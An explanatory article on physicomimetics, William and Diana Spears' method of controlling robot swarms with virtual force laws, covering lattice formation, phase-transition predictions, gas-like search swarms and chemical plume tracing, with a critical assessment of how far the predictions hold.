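# Physicomimetics: Diana and William Spears on controlling robot swarms with artificial physical forces

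## How artificial forces control a swarm

Physicomimetics, or artificial physics, is a method of controlling a group of robots. Each robot measures where its neighbours are, calculates the forces they would exert on it if all the robots were particles obeying a simple physical law, and moves as if those forces were real. The computer scientists William M. Spears and Diana F. Spears developed the method from the late 1990s onwards, first at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington and then at the University of Wyoming. It belongs to swarm robotics, in which many simple machines act on local information without a central controller directing each one.

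Researchers disagree about what counts as a swarm. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) give the example of a light show in which 400 drones form a picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call this a swarm because the coordination succeeds, while biologists tend not to because they care how the picture is produced. The Spearses' work is closer to the biologists' view, at least in spirit, because the pattern has to come from how the robots act on one another. Such a pattern, which is not written into any single robot's rules, is called an emergent behaviour. An engineer has to work backwards from the pattern she wants to local rules that will produce it, and she would also like the result to be adaptable and predictable.

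William Spears and Diana Spears, who then published as Diana Gordon, wrote *Using Artificial Physics to Control Agents* (1999) with a swarm of micro-air vehicles in mind. These aircraft would be small and cheap enough to lose. A plane would drop a canister of them, and they would spread out, settle into a hexagonal grid and act together as one large radar antenna, which would sharpen the radar image. Vehicles that small could carry only simple sensors and weak processors, so the rules controlling them had to be simple too. The grid also had to survive the loss of some vehicles. The technology for such swarms was still at an early stage, and Spears and Gordon were writing the control software before the aircraft were ready.

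By 2004 both were at Wyoming, where they ran a distributed robotics laboratory and tried the method on real robots. Three of their students earned doctorates on the work. Spears and Spears (2011) collected, by their count, more than twelve years of this work in *Physicomimetics*, a book of 19 chapters by 26 contributors. The first of its five parts is a physics tutorial that a high-school student could follow. The other four cover applications, robot hardware, the prediction and design of swarms, and the use of the same forces to find the best value of a mathematical function.

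### One control cycle

*Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles* (Spears, Spears and colleagues, 2004) describes how agents move in short time steps of length Δt. At each step, an agent senses the distance and bearing of every neighbour within range. (The method in the 1999 paper used only distance, but an agent also needs the bearing to know which way a force points.) The agent calculates a force for each neighbour and adds these forces as vectors. The total force, F, changes the agent's velocity by F·Δt/m, where m is the agent's mass. Friction then reduces this velocity. The agent moves at the resulting velocity, up to a fixed maximum speed, and senses again.

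The size of the force between agents i and j comes from one formula, the force law:

F = G·m_i·m_j / r^p

Here r is the distance between the two agents, m_i and m_j are their masses (all equal to 1 in the experiments), G sets the strength of the force, and p sets how steeply it falls with distance. With p = 2 this is Newton's law of gravitation. Unlike gravity, the artificial force repels when r is smaller than the desired spacing R, attracts when r is between R and 1.5R, is zero beyond that, and never exceeds a maximum, Fmax.

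The standard settings were R = 50, G = 1,200, p = 2 and Fmax = 1. With these settings, two agents less than about 35 units apart repel each other with the maximum force of 1. The repulsion weakens to 0.48 as the gap nears 50. Just past 50, it becomes an attraction of 0.48, which weakens to 0.21 at 75 units, beyond which the force is zero. If an agent is on a line between two neighbours, 40 units from the one on its right and 60 from the one on its left, the right-hand neighbour pushes it left with a force of 0.75 and the left-hand neighbour pulls it left with a force of 0.33. With a time step of 1, the agent gains 1.08 units of speed to the left, before friction, and the two gaps begin to even out towards 50 each.

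Most of these quantities have a counterpart in hardware. Δt is the time a robot needs to take its sensor readings. Fmax limits how hard it has to accelerate. Friction determines whether it stops between readings or keeps rolling. The cycle produces a way point for the robot to head for. Spears and colleagues relied on lower-level software to steer the robot there and guarantee that it hits nothing on the way.

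### Why the force law makes hexagons

The agents form hexagons because they keep a distance R from their neighbours, although the formula doesn't specify a shape. The same pattern can be drawn with a compass, by placing the centres of six circles on the rim of a seventh, all of radius R, so that each of the six passes through the centres of the two beside it. Three agents that are all R apart form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 60 degrees. Six such triangles fit around one agent, so its six neighbours form a hexagon with it in the middle. When every agent is surrounded this way, the swarm forms a hexagonal lattice, which some authors call triangular.

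The force cuts off at 1.5R so that each agent responds only to its nearest neighbors. In a perfect lattice, the next agents out are √3·R away, or about 1.73R. If they also attracted, they would pull on an arrangement that already has the right spacing.

Physicists would describe the same thing in terms of potential energy, the work needed to move an agent to its position against the virtual forces. Each agent is surrounded by a circular trough of low potential energy at distance R. Where the troughs of several agents cross, the energy is even lower, and agents come to rest there. Each agent only adds up the forces on itself and never calculates this energy landscape, though its presence shapes the landscape for the others.

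In simulation, Spears and colleagues started 200 agents in a tight random clump, as if just released from a canister, and ran them for 1,000 steps. They scored the result by taking pairs of agents 2R apart and measuring how far the angles between the lines joining each pair differed from the nearest multiple of 60 degrees. The finished lattices averaged 5.6 degrees over 40 runs, compared with 15 degrees for a random arrangement. The lattices were good but not perfect. The example they show has a flaw near the centre and a ragged outline, which is expected because no agent has any information about the outline.

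In the simulations, agents also gathered in small clusters, which the designers had not planned. The clusters averaged about two and a half agents per lattice point. Clustering depends on the strength of the force, and it is useful because it gives the lattice spare agents.

To test how a lattice of 99 agents responds to damage, Spears and colleagues removed 10 at random, then another 20, then another 20. The lattice shrank, but what remained kept its hexagonal structure. Losing one agent from a cluster leaves others at the same point, and agents out of sensing range are unaffected. If a point loses so many agents that the forces on its neighbours no longer balance, an agent may break away from a nearby cluster and can end up filling a hole. The evidence is a sequence of pictures without an error score. The test also removed agents completely, whereas a robot that breaks down and stays in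 place still exerts a virtual force on every robot that senses it.

### Squares, spin and repair

A square lattice is harder to form because each agent has neighbours at two distances, R along the edges and √2·R along the diagonals, and distance alone does not tell it which neighbour is which. Measuring angles or counting neighbours would help but would require more sensing. Spears and Gordon instead labelled half the agents "spin up" and half "spin down", terms borrowed from particle physics that do not refer to rotation here. If the labels alternate along the edges of a square, as on a chessboard, agents of unlike spin stand R apart and agents of like spin stand √2·R apart. So when an agent senses a neighbour of its own spin, it divides the distance by √2 before applying the same force law. With this one extra bit of information per agent, the swarm forms squares instead of hexagons, and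 it returns to hexagons if the agents ignore the bit.

The first square lattices were poor. After 4,000 steps, the angular error still averaged 12.8 degrees over 40 runs (the worst possible is 45). Neighboring agents formed proper squares, but large faults divided the swarm into separate, misaligned lattices.

The repair uses the clusters again. Agents that share a lattice point almost always have the same spin. If one of them flips its spin, it no longer fits where it is and flies off to a point that suits its new spin, or to an empty one. Spears and Gordon added a rule that an agent with a very close neighbour (less than 1 unit away, when R is 50) flips its spin with a small probability. Because only agents in clusters do this, no flip opens a hole. The spare agents keep moving between points, which fills gaps and also removes many of the larger faults. The mean error fell to 4.9 degrees,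 but the standard deviation across runs was 6.0 degrees, so some swarms must still have ended up well out of line.

Agents need more information to form a perfect lattice. In the 1999 paper, 225 agents formed a flawless square in each of ten runs, but each agent had a compass and a label giving its place in the order of rows and columns.

*Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares the Spearses' force law for square lattices, which it treats as an established solution, with a newer law. Even after extensive tuning, the Spearses' law only rarely reached the regularity that the test required. The conditions were not quite equal. The paper doesn't mention spin-flip repair, and the newer law gives every agent a compass. The paper also assumes so much friction that agents carry no momentum, which Spears and colleagues had credited with helping agents out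 of bad arrangements. Still, the result is consistent with the 12.8 degrees from the original experiments, where spin without repair produced squares locally but disorder overall.

### How it differs from other swarm methods

Most swarm research takes its models from animals. In the best known example, Craig Reynolds's 1987 flocking program, each simulated bird avoids collisions, stays near the flock and matches its neighbours' velocity. This requires each agent to measure how its neighbours are moving, which Spears and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also wanted exact formations and had no need for lifelike movement.

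Behaviour-based and rule-based methods are closer to physicomimetics in practice. For example, if each robot finds the angle of its two nearest neighbours and turns away from it, the group will disperse much as repelling particles do. But this rule sets each robot's velocity directly, without using force, mass or energy. Spears and Gordon admitted that the distinction looks subtle, but they thought it important because a system with real force laws should behave like matter, which physicists already have tools to analyse.

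Oussama Khatib's potential fields, from 1986, already used artificial forces to guide a robot past obstacles to a goal. Reif and Wang (1999), in *Social potential fields*, explain the idea with electric charges. If the robot and the obstacles have negative charges and the goal has a positive one, the goal attracts the robot and the obstacles repel it. The robot may get stuck on the way, at a point where the potential is lower than in the surrounding area but which is not the goal. In potential-field work the environment usually exerts the forces on a single robot, whereas in physicomimetics the robots exert forces on one another. Each robot in physicomimetics also calculates only the force at its own position, while potential-field methods, as Spears and Gordon describe them, derive forces from a map of the whole field.

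The method most similar to physicomimetics is Reif and Wang's, in which robots also attract and repel one another. Their framework is more general. A global controller can set a different law, built from several terms, for every pair of robots or groups, and the laws need not be mutual, so a guard can follow a leader that does not respond to it. This generality requires many settings, and Reif and Wang acknowledged that they knew of no procedure for deriving the laws from a desired behaviour. Even the forward problem, working out how a set of bodies will move under given potentials, has no known efficient solution in general. The Spearses avoid these difficulties with a narrower method. They use one law with a handful of settings, and they design the hexagon with school geometry that happens to suit that shape. This works for lattices but does not show how to design a law for other patterns.

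Unlike the Spearses, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, group artificial potential fields with Reynolds's flocks as rule-based methods that need new rules for each task. Their own system keeps the potential fields but uses a neural network to adjust the weight of each.

### Is nature lazy?

Spears and Spears gave two reasons for modeling swarm control on physics. The first is that physics is "the most predictive science", so a swarm built on it should also be predictable. The second is that "nature is lazy". *Nature Is Lazy*, the book's opening chapter, explains that physical systems do the minimum work necessary, which is very important for robots because their power is limited (Spears, 2011).

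The claim about laziness confuses virtual potential energy with battery charge. A physicomimetic swarm lowers its virtual potential energy, which is a number that describes the arrangement of the agents. In the simulation, this energy turns into motion and friction turns the motion into heat, so total energy is conserved. But a real robot's motors draw all the energy for motion from the battery, which recovers none of it when the robot slows down. This objection is an inference from the method's equations and from work on other swarms, and does not rest on battery measurements.

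Spears and colleagues found that a swarm that starts with more potential energy does more work on the way to its low-energy state and tends to form better and larger lattices. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the swarm minimizes effort. The force between two agents is still at nearly half its maximum strength when it reverses direction at the desired spacing, so even a small overshoot produces a strong force back. Friction damps this motion, but related methods can have similar problems. *A Framework for Autonomous Robot Deployment with Perfect Demand Satisfaction* (2019) describes a virtual-force scheme in which forces from several directions make robots oscillate and cause many unnecessary movements.

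A robot that travels only a short distance can still use a lot of energy, because it draws power while standing still. The wheeled robots that the Wyoming group built for the 2004 paper began every cycle with a sensor sweep of about 22 seconds, and they repeated the cycle until someone switched them off or they ran out of power. In *Time, Travel, and Energy in the Uniform Dispersion Problem*, Amir and Bruckstein (2024) studied robots that enter an unknown grid through one door and spread out to fill it. They measured a robot's energy use as the time it stays active before it settles. They proved that robots with limited sensing range can minimize total travel in every such environment, but that no method lets them minimize energy in every one. Their robots do not use virtual forces, so the theorem does not carry over to lattices, but it does show that minimizing travel does not always minimize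 energy.

The claim partly holds for robots on wheels, which can stand still without using energy to drive once the forces on them balance. Fixed-wing aircraft can hold formation with one another but cannot stop over a fixed point, as Apker and Potter (2012) point out in *Robotic Swarms as Solids, Liquids and Gasses*. If the micro-air vehicles of 1999 had fixed wings, they would have to keep their engines running to hold the radar grid together, however low its virtual potential energy.

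## Predicting a swarm from its force law

The Spearses' other reason for building swarms on physics was predictability. Designers often cannot tell in advance what a group of interacting agents will do, and Spears and colleagues found it "quite disconcerting" when such a group behaves oddly and nobody can explain why. They argued that ordinary physics applies to a swarm that runs on force laws, so a designer can calculate what the swarm will do and which settings would change it. Spears and Spears went further in the preface to their book, writing that the equations of physics "codify emergent behavior".

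This argument depends on four conditions. The virtual forces must obey rules that can be used in physics calculations. A simple hand calculation for a few agents must hold for the whole swarm. The result must relate the swarm's behaviour to settings that the designer controls, such as G, R, p and Fmax, so that it helps people build a swarm as well as explain one. Real robots must follow the forces closely enough for the calculation to apply to them. The hexagonal lattice is a good test case because the Spearses analysed it in detail.

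In simulation the forces do follow the rules, because the designers wrote them that way. The force between two agents acts along the line joining them and depends only on their distance. The work needed to bring an agent to a given place is therefore the same by every route, so the agent can be assigned a potential energy there. Two agents also exert equal and opposite forces on each other. In William Spears's *formation newton* (2011), a simulation that accompanies the book, a red dot marks the swarm's centre of mass. The dot stays still while the agents spread out and settle, as conservation of momentum requires.

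Real robots can break these rules because their sensors make errors. If one robot measures the gap to its neighbour as slightly less than R, and the neighbour measures it as slightly more, the first backs away while the second follows.

### A sudden break-up

The Spearses' best-known prediction grew out of a surprising result in 1999, when Spears and Gordon weakened the force to see how the clusters would respond. They let 200 agents settle for 1,000 steps at G = 1,200 and then lowered G by 0.5 at every step. To measure clustering, they averaged the number of agents within 0.2R of each agent, including the agent itself, so a score of 1 means that every agent is alone.

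As G decreased, the score hardly changed until G reached about 700. It then dropped quickly, and by G = 600 the agents had all separated. Spears and Gordon had expected the score to fall steadily. They compared the drop to a phase transition, an abrupt change like the melting of a solid, and left the full explanation for later.

Gordon-Spears and Spears (2003) gave the explanation in *Analysis of a Phase Transition in a Physics-Based Multiagent System*, and Spears and colleagues set it out in full the following year. They first took seven agents that had settled into a hexagon, with one in the middle, and calculated the potential energy that an eighth agent would have at each point. At G = 1,200, a well of low energy surrounded the central agent, so an eighth agent placed nearby would stay and form a cluster. The well was smaller at G = 800. At G = 600 there was no well, and the eighth agent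 would slide out through one of the gaps between the outer agents.

These gaps make it possible to calculate where the change happens. Suppose two agents, A and B, share the centre of the hexagon, with one agent at each corner, and A moves slightly to the right, towards the middle of a gap. B is almost on top of A, so it repels A with the largest force allowed, Fmax.

Four of the corner agents resist the move. The two on the right lie 30 degrees above and below A's path, and A is now slightly less than R from them, so they repel it back towards the centre. The two on the left lie at the same angles on the other side, and A is now slightly more than R from them, so they attract it back towards the centre. The last two corner agents are directly above and below A, and their forces cancel.

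Each of the four forces has a size of G/R^p, and a fraction √3/2 of it (the cosine of 30 degrees) acts along A's path. The total force holding A in the cluster is therefore

4 × (√3/2) × G/R^p = 2√3·G/R^p

A stays as long as this is greater than Fmax. The cluster breaks up when the two are equal, which happens at

G_t = Fmax·R^p / (2√3)

With the standard settings R = 50, p = 2 and Fmax = 1, G_t is 2,500 divided by 3.46, or 722. At G = 1,200 the four neighbours hold A with a force of 1.66 against a push of 1, but at G = 600 they hold it with only 0.83. The break-up is sudden because the forces on clusters throughout the lattice are similar, so the clusters separate at about the same value of G.

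The derivation depends on the force law's abrupt switch from repulsion to attraction at distance R, so even a tiny movement by A meets strong resistance. If the force faded smoothly to zero at R, as a spring's does, the neighbours would barely resist a small movement and B would push A away. This fits William Spears's report, in the notes to *formation newton*, that clusters did not form when the agents used a spring law. Apker and Potter build their lattices with the Lennard-Jones force, a formula for the forces between molecules that also passes smoothly through zero. The formula for G_t therefore applies only to the Spearses' artificial force law, which has no natural counterpart, although their method of balancing forces comes from physics. A designer who chooses another law has to do a new analysis.

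### How well the law predicts

Spears and colleagues tested the law on 18 combinations of settings, with R between 25 and 100, Fmax between 0.5 and 2, and p between 1.5 and 3. For each combination they ran 200 agents ten times. They let the swarm settle at a high G, then lowered G gradually and recorded the value at which the average cluster size fell below 1.5. With the standard settings, this happened at G = 687, compared with the predicted 722. All 18 averages were within 6% of the predictions, which ranged from 36 to 289,000.

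That range makes the result look stronger than it is. G has units of force times distance to the power p. If R, p and Fmax are the only settings that matter, then for any given p the law must be a constant times Fmax·R^p just to have the right units, and this accounts for most of the spread in the predictions. The derivation adds the value of that constant, 1/(2√3) or about 0.289. In the tests it was between 0.27 and 0.29.

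The square lattice provides a better test. Applying the same reasoning to the neighbours in a square gives G_t = Fmax·R^p/(2√2 + 2), so the ratio G_t/(Fmax·R^p) should be 0.207. Over another 18 combinations, it came out between 0.206 and 0.222. The calculation therefore correctly predicts that clusters survive to a lower G in a square lattice than in a hexagonal one, and roughly how much lower.

It is less clear why a calculation with eight agents works so well for 200. This is partly because the force reaches only 1.5R, so agents further away have no direct effect, and the size of the swarm does not appear in the law. But the calculation also assumes one agent at each corner of the hexagon, while the clustered lattices averaged about two and a half agents per point. Two agents at a corner would hold A twice as strongly as one. The error goes the other way on a straight edge of the lattice,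 where only two neighbours resist an agent that moves directly outwards, so they hold it with half the force. These effects are large and nothing in the derivation shows that they should cancel, so the evidence that the small calculation holds for the whole swarm comes from the simulations.

In 17 of the 18 hexagonal cases, the clusters survived to a slightly lower G than predicted, while in the square lattices they nearly always broke up at a slightly higher one. The law leaves out friction, the time step and the agents' top speed. Spears and colleagues acknowledged that including these would require analyzing how the agents move, since a balance of forces only shows whether a cluster can hold together. It can't show how long a swarm takes to settle or whether agents that sense too rarely will overshoot their places.

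The 1999 force law already contained everything needed to derive G_t, but its designers expected the clusters to shrink gradually. They discovered the phase transition by running the simulation. They could then use physics to explain it and predict where it would occur with settings they had not yet tried, which is a real achievement. But they had not used physics to foresee that there would be a transition at all, and a designer worried about unexpected behaviour would want that warning most.

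A formula for a swarm's settings can also be derived without physics. Spears and colleagues, reviewing earlier analyses, knew of three that could be used to set parameters, and two of these dealt with behaviour-based systems, which have no force laws. Such formulas are useful because the alternative is usually a long search. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* reports choosing its two force strengths by trying 961 combinations, with 30 simulations of each, for both the hexagonal and the square lattice.

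More recent researchers have not found a general solution. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) describes emergent behaviour as still difficult to predict and borrows phase diagrams from chemistry to map how the settings of existing controllers affect a swarm. Jin and colleagues call the link between local rules and group behaviour a central challenge for the field.

### Choosing the best force strength

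G_t separates clustered lattices from unclustered ones, but it doesn't show which value of G produces the best lattice. A swarm that starts with more potential energy tends to form a larger and better lattice, so Spears and colleagues calculated which value of G maximizes the potential energy at the start, when all the agents are packed together.

Consider two agents and the work needed to bring them together from a distance of 1.5R. The attraction outside R reduces the work, and the repulsion inside R adds to it. When p = 2 and G is no more than Fmax·R², the total is

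V = 2√(G·Fmax) − 4G/(3R)

V first rises with G and then falls. A higher G strengthens the attraction over its whole range, but it strengthens the repulsion only at distances where the force is still below Fmax. Eventually the extra attraction outweighs the extra repulsion. The peak is at G = (9/16)·Fmax·R², which is 1,406 with the standard settings. Spears and colleagues called this value G_V, and for other values of p (except 1) the formula is

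G_V = Fmax·R^p·[2 − 1.5^(1−p)]^(p/(1−p))

G_V does not depend on the number of agents, because every pair stores the same energy when all the agents start at one point. In the simulations the agents started in a tight clump, and the energy peaked at about 1,300. The best lattices had come from values between 1,200 and 1,400, so the prediction was close.

However, the peak is very broad. According to the formula, any G between 1,000 and 1,900 stores within 3% of the maximum, so a good match with the best lattices is not a demanding test. Starting energy also can't fully explain the size of the lattice. At G = 2,400 the swarm stores only about 9% less energy than at the peak, but Spears and colleagues counted 16 clusters there, compared with 29 at G = 1,200. (These counts are hard to reconcile with their average of two and a half agents per cluster, which would spread 200 agents over at least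 80 points.)

To use the two formulas, a designer chooses R to suit the task and Fmax to suit the robots, picks a value of p, and then calculates G. If she wants no clusters, Spears and colleagues recommend about 0.9 times G_t, which is 650 in the standard case. The lattice then behaves rather like a liquid. For a large, rigid lattice with spare agents at its points, she uses G_V. For the smallest possible formation, she raises G to Fmax·(1.5R)^p, or 5,625, where the force is at its maximum throughout its range. The 200 agents then gather into four clusters, arranged in a diamond, and raising G further has no effect. In *formation newton* a display shows G_t for the current settings, so users can watch the clusters break up as they move G below it.

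### Seven robots

Gordon-Spears and Spears reported that their analysis had been "quite effective" for setting parameters on real robots. For the trials, Spears and colleagues built seven wheeled robots from inexpensive kits, each with 32 kilobytes of memory, and ran the same program on all of them. To find its neighbours, each robot scanned a full circle with two infrared distance sensors and looked for sudden changes in the readings. It ignored anything too narrow to be another robot, such as a chair leg, or too wide, such as a wall. The sensors had an error of about 10%.

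The team used the theory to choose G = 270, with p = 2 and Fmax = 1, for a desired spacing of 23 inches. From random starting positions, the robots formed a hexagon with one robot in the middle in all ten runs, after about seven cycles on average. The final gaps were between 20.5 and 26 inches, at most 3 inches off. A 10% sensor error at the desired spacing is 2.3 inches, so the robots did nearly as well as their sensors allowed.

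In a second experiment, the team added four light sensors to each robot, which produced an extra virtual force towards a bright window. The robots formed a hexagon, then moved together towards the light, covering about a foot in 13 cycles. Over ten runs, they kept their formation about as accurately as before.

These trials show that real robots can follow the virtual forces well enough to form a small lattice and move it slowly. The conditions were favourable because the robots could turn on the spot and so move much like the simulated particles. Apker and Potter later criticised early work on physicomimetics for assuming this kind of free movement, which led to unrealistic expectations of other vehicles.

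The trials don't test the phase law, because two solid robots cannot occupy the same point, so there are no clusters to break up at any value of G. The formulas give a G_t of 153 and a G_V of 298 for these robots, so the chosen value of 270 is close to the recommended setting for a clustered lattice. The recommended setting for an unclustered lattice is about 137. Spears and colleagues report results for only one value, so their results don't show whether 270 worked better than 137 would have, or whether the choice mattered much.

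In simulation, the spare agents used for repairs share lattice points, but robots on the ground cannot, so a real swarm would have to keep its spares somewhere else.

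## Moving swarms and real vehicles: how far the predictions reach

A hexagonal lattice is easy to analyse because it stays in place once it settles. Most work for robots involves moving, often through places the designer has never seen. The Wyoming group tried two such jobs that needed a physics of flow: searching an area full of large obstacles and finding the source of a chemical leak.

### A swarm that behaves like a gas

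In the search task, robots start at one end of a corridor, which might be a tunnel or a strip of city, and sweep to the other end looking for mines or survivors. Each robot senses only what is nearby and knows which way the far end lies. A lattice does this badly because when it splits around a building, the robots on one side cannot sense those on the other. The two halves never rejoin, and the ground behind the building goes unsearched. A gas would flow around the building and then expand to fill the space behind it.

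Wesley Kerr, then a student at Wyoming, designed two gas-like controllers with Diana Spears, William Spears and the physicist David Thayer. Their paper on both appeared in *Proceedings 3rd NASA/IEEE Workshop on Formal Approaches to Agent-Based Systems* (Hinchey, Rash and colleagues, 2004). One controller keeps the usual force law but makes it repulsive at every distance, removes friction and adds a pull towards the far end. The other has no forces between robots and uses kinetic theory, a way of calculating the average behaviour of a gas from the motion and collisions of its particles.

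Under kinetic theory, a robot travels in a straight line at constant speed until it has a virtual collision. This can happen whenever it comes close to another robot, before the two touch. The collision preserves the pair's total momentum and energy, but their new directions are partly random. Near a wall, the robot picks a new velocity at random from a distribution that depends on a "temperature", T, set by the designer. A higher T makes the robots faster.

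Collisions spread the robots out but do not carry them down the corridor. To do that, the group adapted Couette flow, in which a fluid flows between two parallel walls because one of them slides and drags it along. The group imagined both walls sliding towards the goal. A robot that comes near a wall adds the wall's imaginary speed, v_wall, to its own velocity in the goal direction.

Each controller had trouble with obstacles. The force-based robots could not enter the gap between two buildings that stood close together, because both buildings repelled them. The kinetic robots could enter the gap, but those far from the side walls got little push. A straggler that bounced backwards off an obstacle might keep going the wrong way because there were no robots behind it to knock it back. The group later gave the sides of obstacles an imaginary sliding motion too.

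### What the gas laws predict

For a gas at rest in two dimensions, the probability that a particle has speed v is proportional to v·e^(−mv²/2kT). Here m is the particle's mass and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Averaging over all speeds gives

⟨v⟩ = ¼·√(8πkT/m)

To double the robots' speed, a designer therefore quadruples T. The particles of such a gas also spread evenly, so n robots in an area divided into c equal cells should average n/c per cell.

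The flow along the corridor has an equally simple formula. If only one wall slides, each layer of fluid drags on the layers beside it, and in a steady flow these drags balance only when the speed changes by the same amount from each layer to the next. The velocity towards the goal must then rise in a straight line across the corridor:

v_y = v_wall·x/D

where x is the distance from the stationary wall and D is the corridor's width. With both walls sliding, every layer moves at v_wall.

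Kerr and colleagues compared these formulas with simulations in empty spaces, using eight values of the relevant setting and 20 runs for each. The errors were below 10% for average speed and below 20% for the spread of the robots and the flow. Spears, Kerr and Spears, in *Fluid-Like Swarms with Predictable Macroscopic Behavior*, then added obstacles covering up to half the area, although the formulas assume none. The robots' spread stayed within 10% of the prediction and their average speed within 2%, but the error in the flow, generally under 20% without obstacles, grew sharply with more obstacles.

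Spears, Kerr and Spears were surprised that the first two predictions held up so well, but there is a physical reason. A gas at rest spreads evenly, and its particles have the same average speed in a container of any shape. Obstacles only change the shape. The swarm as a whole was not moving in either experiment, because the walls did not slide and the robots had no goal. Obstacles did make the one prediction about a moving swarm less accurate.

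With v_wall at 4 and no obstacles, robots in the eighth of the corridor nearest the sliding wall should average 3.75. They fell a little short because random collisions, which the formula does not include, sent some of them backwards. Obstacles sent more of them backwards. Until obstacles filled about 30% of the space, velocity still rose linearly towards the sliding wall, but less steeply, as if the wall had slowed down. A designer could compensate by raising v_wall, but Spears, Kerr and Spears did not derive how much to raise it, so she would have to find out by simulation. Their conclusion that theory could largely replace simulation in choosing settings therefore suits open ground better than the city blocks they had in mind.

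The tests are also partly circular. The group adapted its program from a textbook simulation of a gas, so agreement with gas theory mainly shows that the program works. Spears, Kerr and Spears counted this as an advantage, because a programmer who knows the right answer in advance can spot a bug. The tests did settle whether gas laws would work for only 300 robots, which nobody could assume, since a cubic centimetre of ordinary gas holds about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules.

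The force-based gas was easier to predict. If all the robots start at one point and there is no friction, all their potential energy turns into motion, and the average of their squared speeds should be (N − 1)·V, where N is the number of robots and V is the energy stored in each pair. In simulations with 100 robots, the error was under 0.07%. Kerr and colleagues recommended this version when predictability matters most, and the kinetic version when an enemy must not be able to guess where a particular robot will go. The owner of a kinetic swarm can know how it will spread on average but can't be sure that a given robot will stay out of a given place.

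In his chapter of the book by Spears and Spears, Kerr compared the gas swarm with an ant-inspired controller. He measured coverage over time, the total area covered, and coverage of the "shadow" behind obstacles. Spears, Kerr and Spears summed up the group's comparisons with behaviour-based controllers by writing that kinetic theory "performs competitively", even when the other controller has more information. Because this doesn't mean the gas swarm performs better, the case for it depends heavily on how well designers can predict its behaviour.

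### Finding a chemical leak

The designers of a gas swarm invent the physics it follows, but robots looking for a leak must also cope with real airflow, which the designers can't control.

Earlier methods took inspiration from animals such as lobsters and moths. In chemotaxis, a robot moves towards higher concentrations of the chemical. This often leads it to a place where the chemical has collected, such as the corner of a room. It also gives little guidance close to the leak, where the concentration levels off at its peak. In anemotaxis, a robot inside the plume moves upwind, but a large eddy can send it round in circles.

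Zarzhitsky, Spears and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Chemical Plume Tracing Using Fluid Dynamics*, combined the two kinds of information in a method they called fluxotaxis. They multiplied the density of the chemical, ρ, by the velocity of the air, V. The result, ρV, is the mass flux: the mass of chemical that crosses a unit of area each second. Its divergence, written ∇·(ρV), is the rate at which more chemical leaves a small region than enters it. Along a single line, with u as the wind speed, it is

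d(ρu)/dx = u·dρ/dx + ρ·du/dx

The first term depends on how the concentration changes from place to place, and the second on how the wind changes.

Suppose a wind of 2 metres per second blows through a box one metre long. The air carries 3 grams of chemical per cubic metre as it enters and 5 grams as it leaves. Each second, 6 grams enter through every square metre of the upwind side and 10 grams leave through every square metre of the downwind side. The extra 4 grams must come from inside the box. The divergence theorem, a result in calculus, extends this to regions of any shape, where the total divergence inside equals the net flow out through the surface. This total is positive around a leak and negative in a sink, where the air slows and the chemical piles up, although the smell may be just as strong in both.

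The extra 4 grams could also have been in the box already. When a puff of gas drifts past, the divergence is positive along its trailing edge even though nothing is leaking there. Because mass is conserved, a positive divergence indicates a source only if the amount of chemical in the region is not falling.

Fluxotaxis uses the lattice of robots as fluid simulations use a grid, estimating derivatives from the differences between neighbouring points. Each robot measures the air and the chemical at its own position, calculates the divergence and finds the direction in which it increases fastest. The virtual forces hold the formation together, so the whole lattice drifts the way most of the robots are heading, and they don't need to vote on a direction.

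Zarzhitsky and colleagues proved that the method works in several simple one-dimensional cases. In one, air blows outwards from the emitter at constant speed and the concentration follows a bell curve centred on the emitter. The divergence then depends only on the slope of the curve. Near the emitter the curve flattens towards its peak, so the divergence rises and the robots move closer. They also proved that the robots leave a sink even if they start at the point of highest concentration, where chemotaxis would keep them.

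The proof for the bell curve holds only within one standard deviation of the emitter. Further out, the slope gets steeper towards the emitter, so the same equation would send the robots away from it. The analysis also leaves out walls, obstacles and turbulence. Zarzhitsky and colleagues said that the formula was "not foolproof" and that they hoped to find a better one.

In *Foundations of swarm robotic chemical plume tracing from a fluid dynamics perspective*, Spears, Thayer and Zarzhitsky (2009) described fluxotaxis as following the gradient of the mass flux and called it "guaranteed to point toward a true source emitter". They simulated robots with realistic limits on their movement, among obstacles, in air ranging from smooth to turbulent. The robots converged quickly on the source, and fluxotaxis outperformed its two leading competitors. *Experimental studies of swarm robotic chemical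 plume tracing using computational fluid dynamics* (Zarzhitsky, Spears and Thayer, 2010) extended the comparison to more kinds of airflow and to many robots among dense obstacles.

Robots guaranteed to head toward the source may still not reach it, because a wall may block the way. The guarantee also depends on good measurements, since robots estimate derivatives from small differences between neighbouring readings, and a modest sensor error can obscure them. The method outperformed smell-following and wind-following in simulations. On real robots, Spears, Thayer and Zarzhitsky reported only that initial indoor experiments "show promise".

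### Vehicles that cannot stop or turn

Spears and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that their simulations left out collisions and did not model how vehicles accelerate and turn. They omitted collisions because they wanted a method that would suit any vehicle. They also conceded that a robot needs memory and planning, which the method lacks, to get out of a dead end.

They answered that physicomimetics was only the middle layer, between the software that steers the vehicle and software that would plan. They wanted to put as much behaviour as possible into this layer because they could derive laws for it. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it limits the claim of predictability, because a law about the middle layer describes the real swarm only if the layer below carries out its instructions and the layer above rarely interferes.

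Later work showed that performance depends on how well the vehicles can carry out the controller's commands. Apker and Potter report that in 2008 Ellis and Wiegand gave each simulated agent a heading and a limited turning rate without changing the controller, and the lattices got worse. Apker and Potter add that the whole swarm becomes unstable if the controller keeps commanding movements that the vehicles cannot make in time.

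Their own remedy is to model the vehicle as a "dumbbell" instead of a single particle, with one particle at the front and one at the back. Virtual forces act on both, and any difference between the forces on the two makes the vehicle turn as well as speed up or slow down. The designer also sets the vehicle's lowest and highest speeds.

A formation of five or more dumbbell agents could only chase a target at less than 2% of the speed that one agent could reach alone. When Apker and Potter added a rule that each agent should align its heading with its neighbours', the formation could move at full speed. Karagüzel, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), who tried their flocking methods on tiny drones, likewise found that individuals that vary their speed need alignment control to move together.

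This remedy loses part of what made physicomimetics attractive. It requires each agent to track how its neighbours are moving, as Reynolds's flocking rules do, and Spears and colleagues expected such rules to make a swarm harder to analyse.

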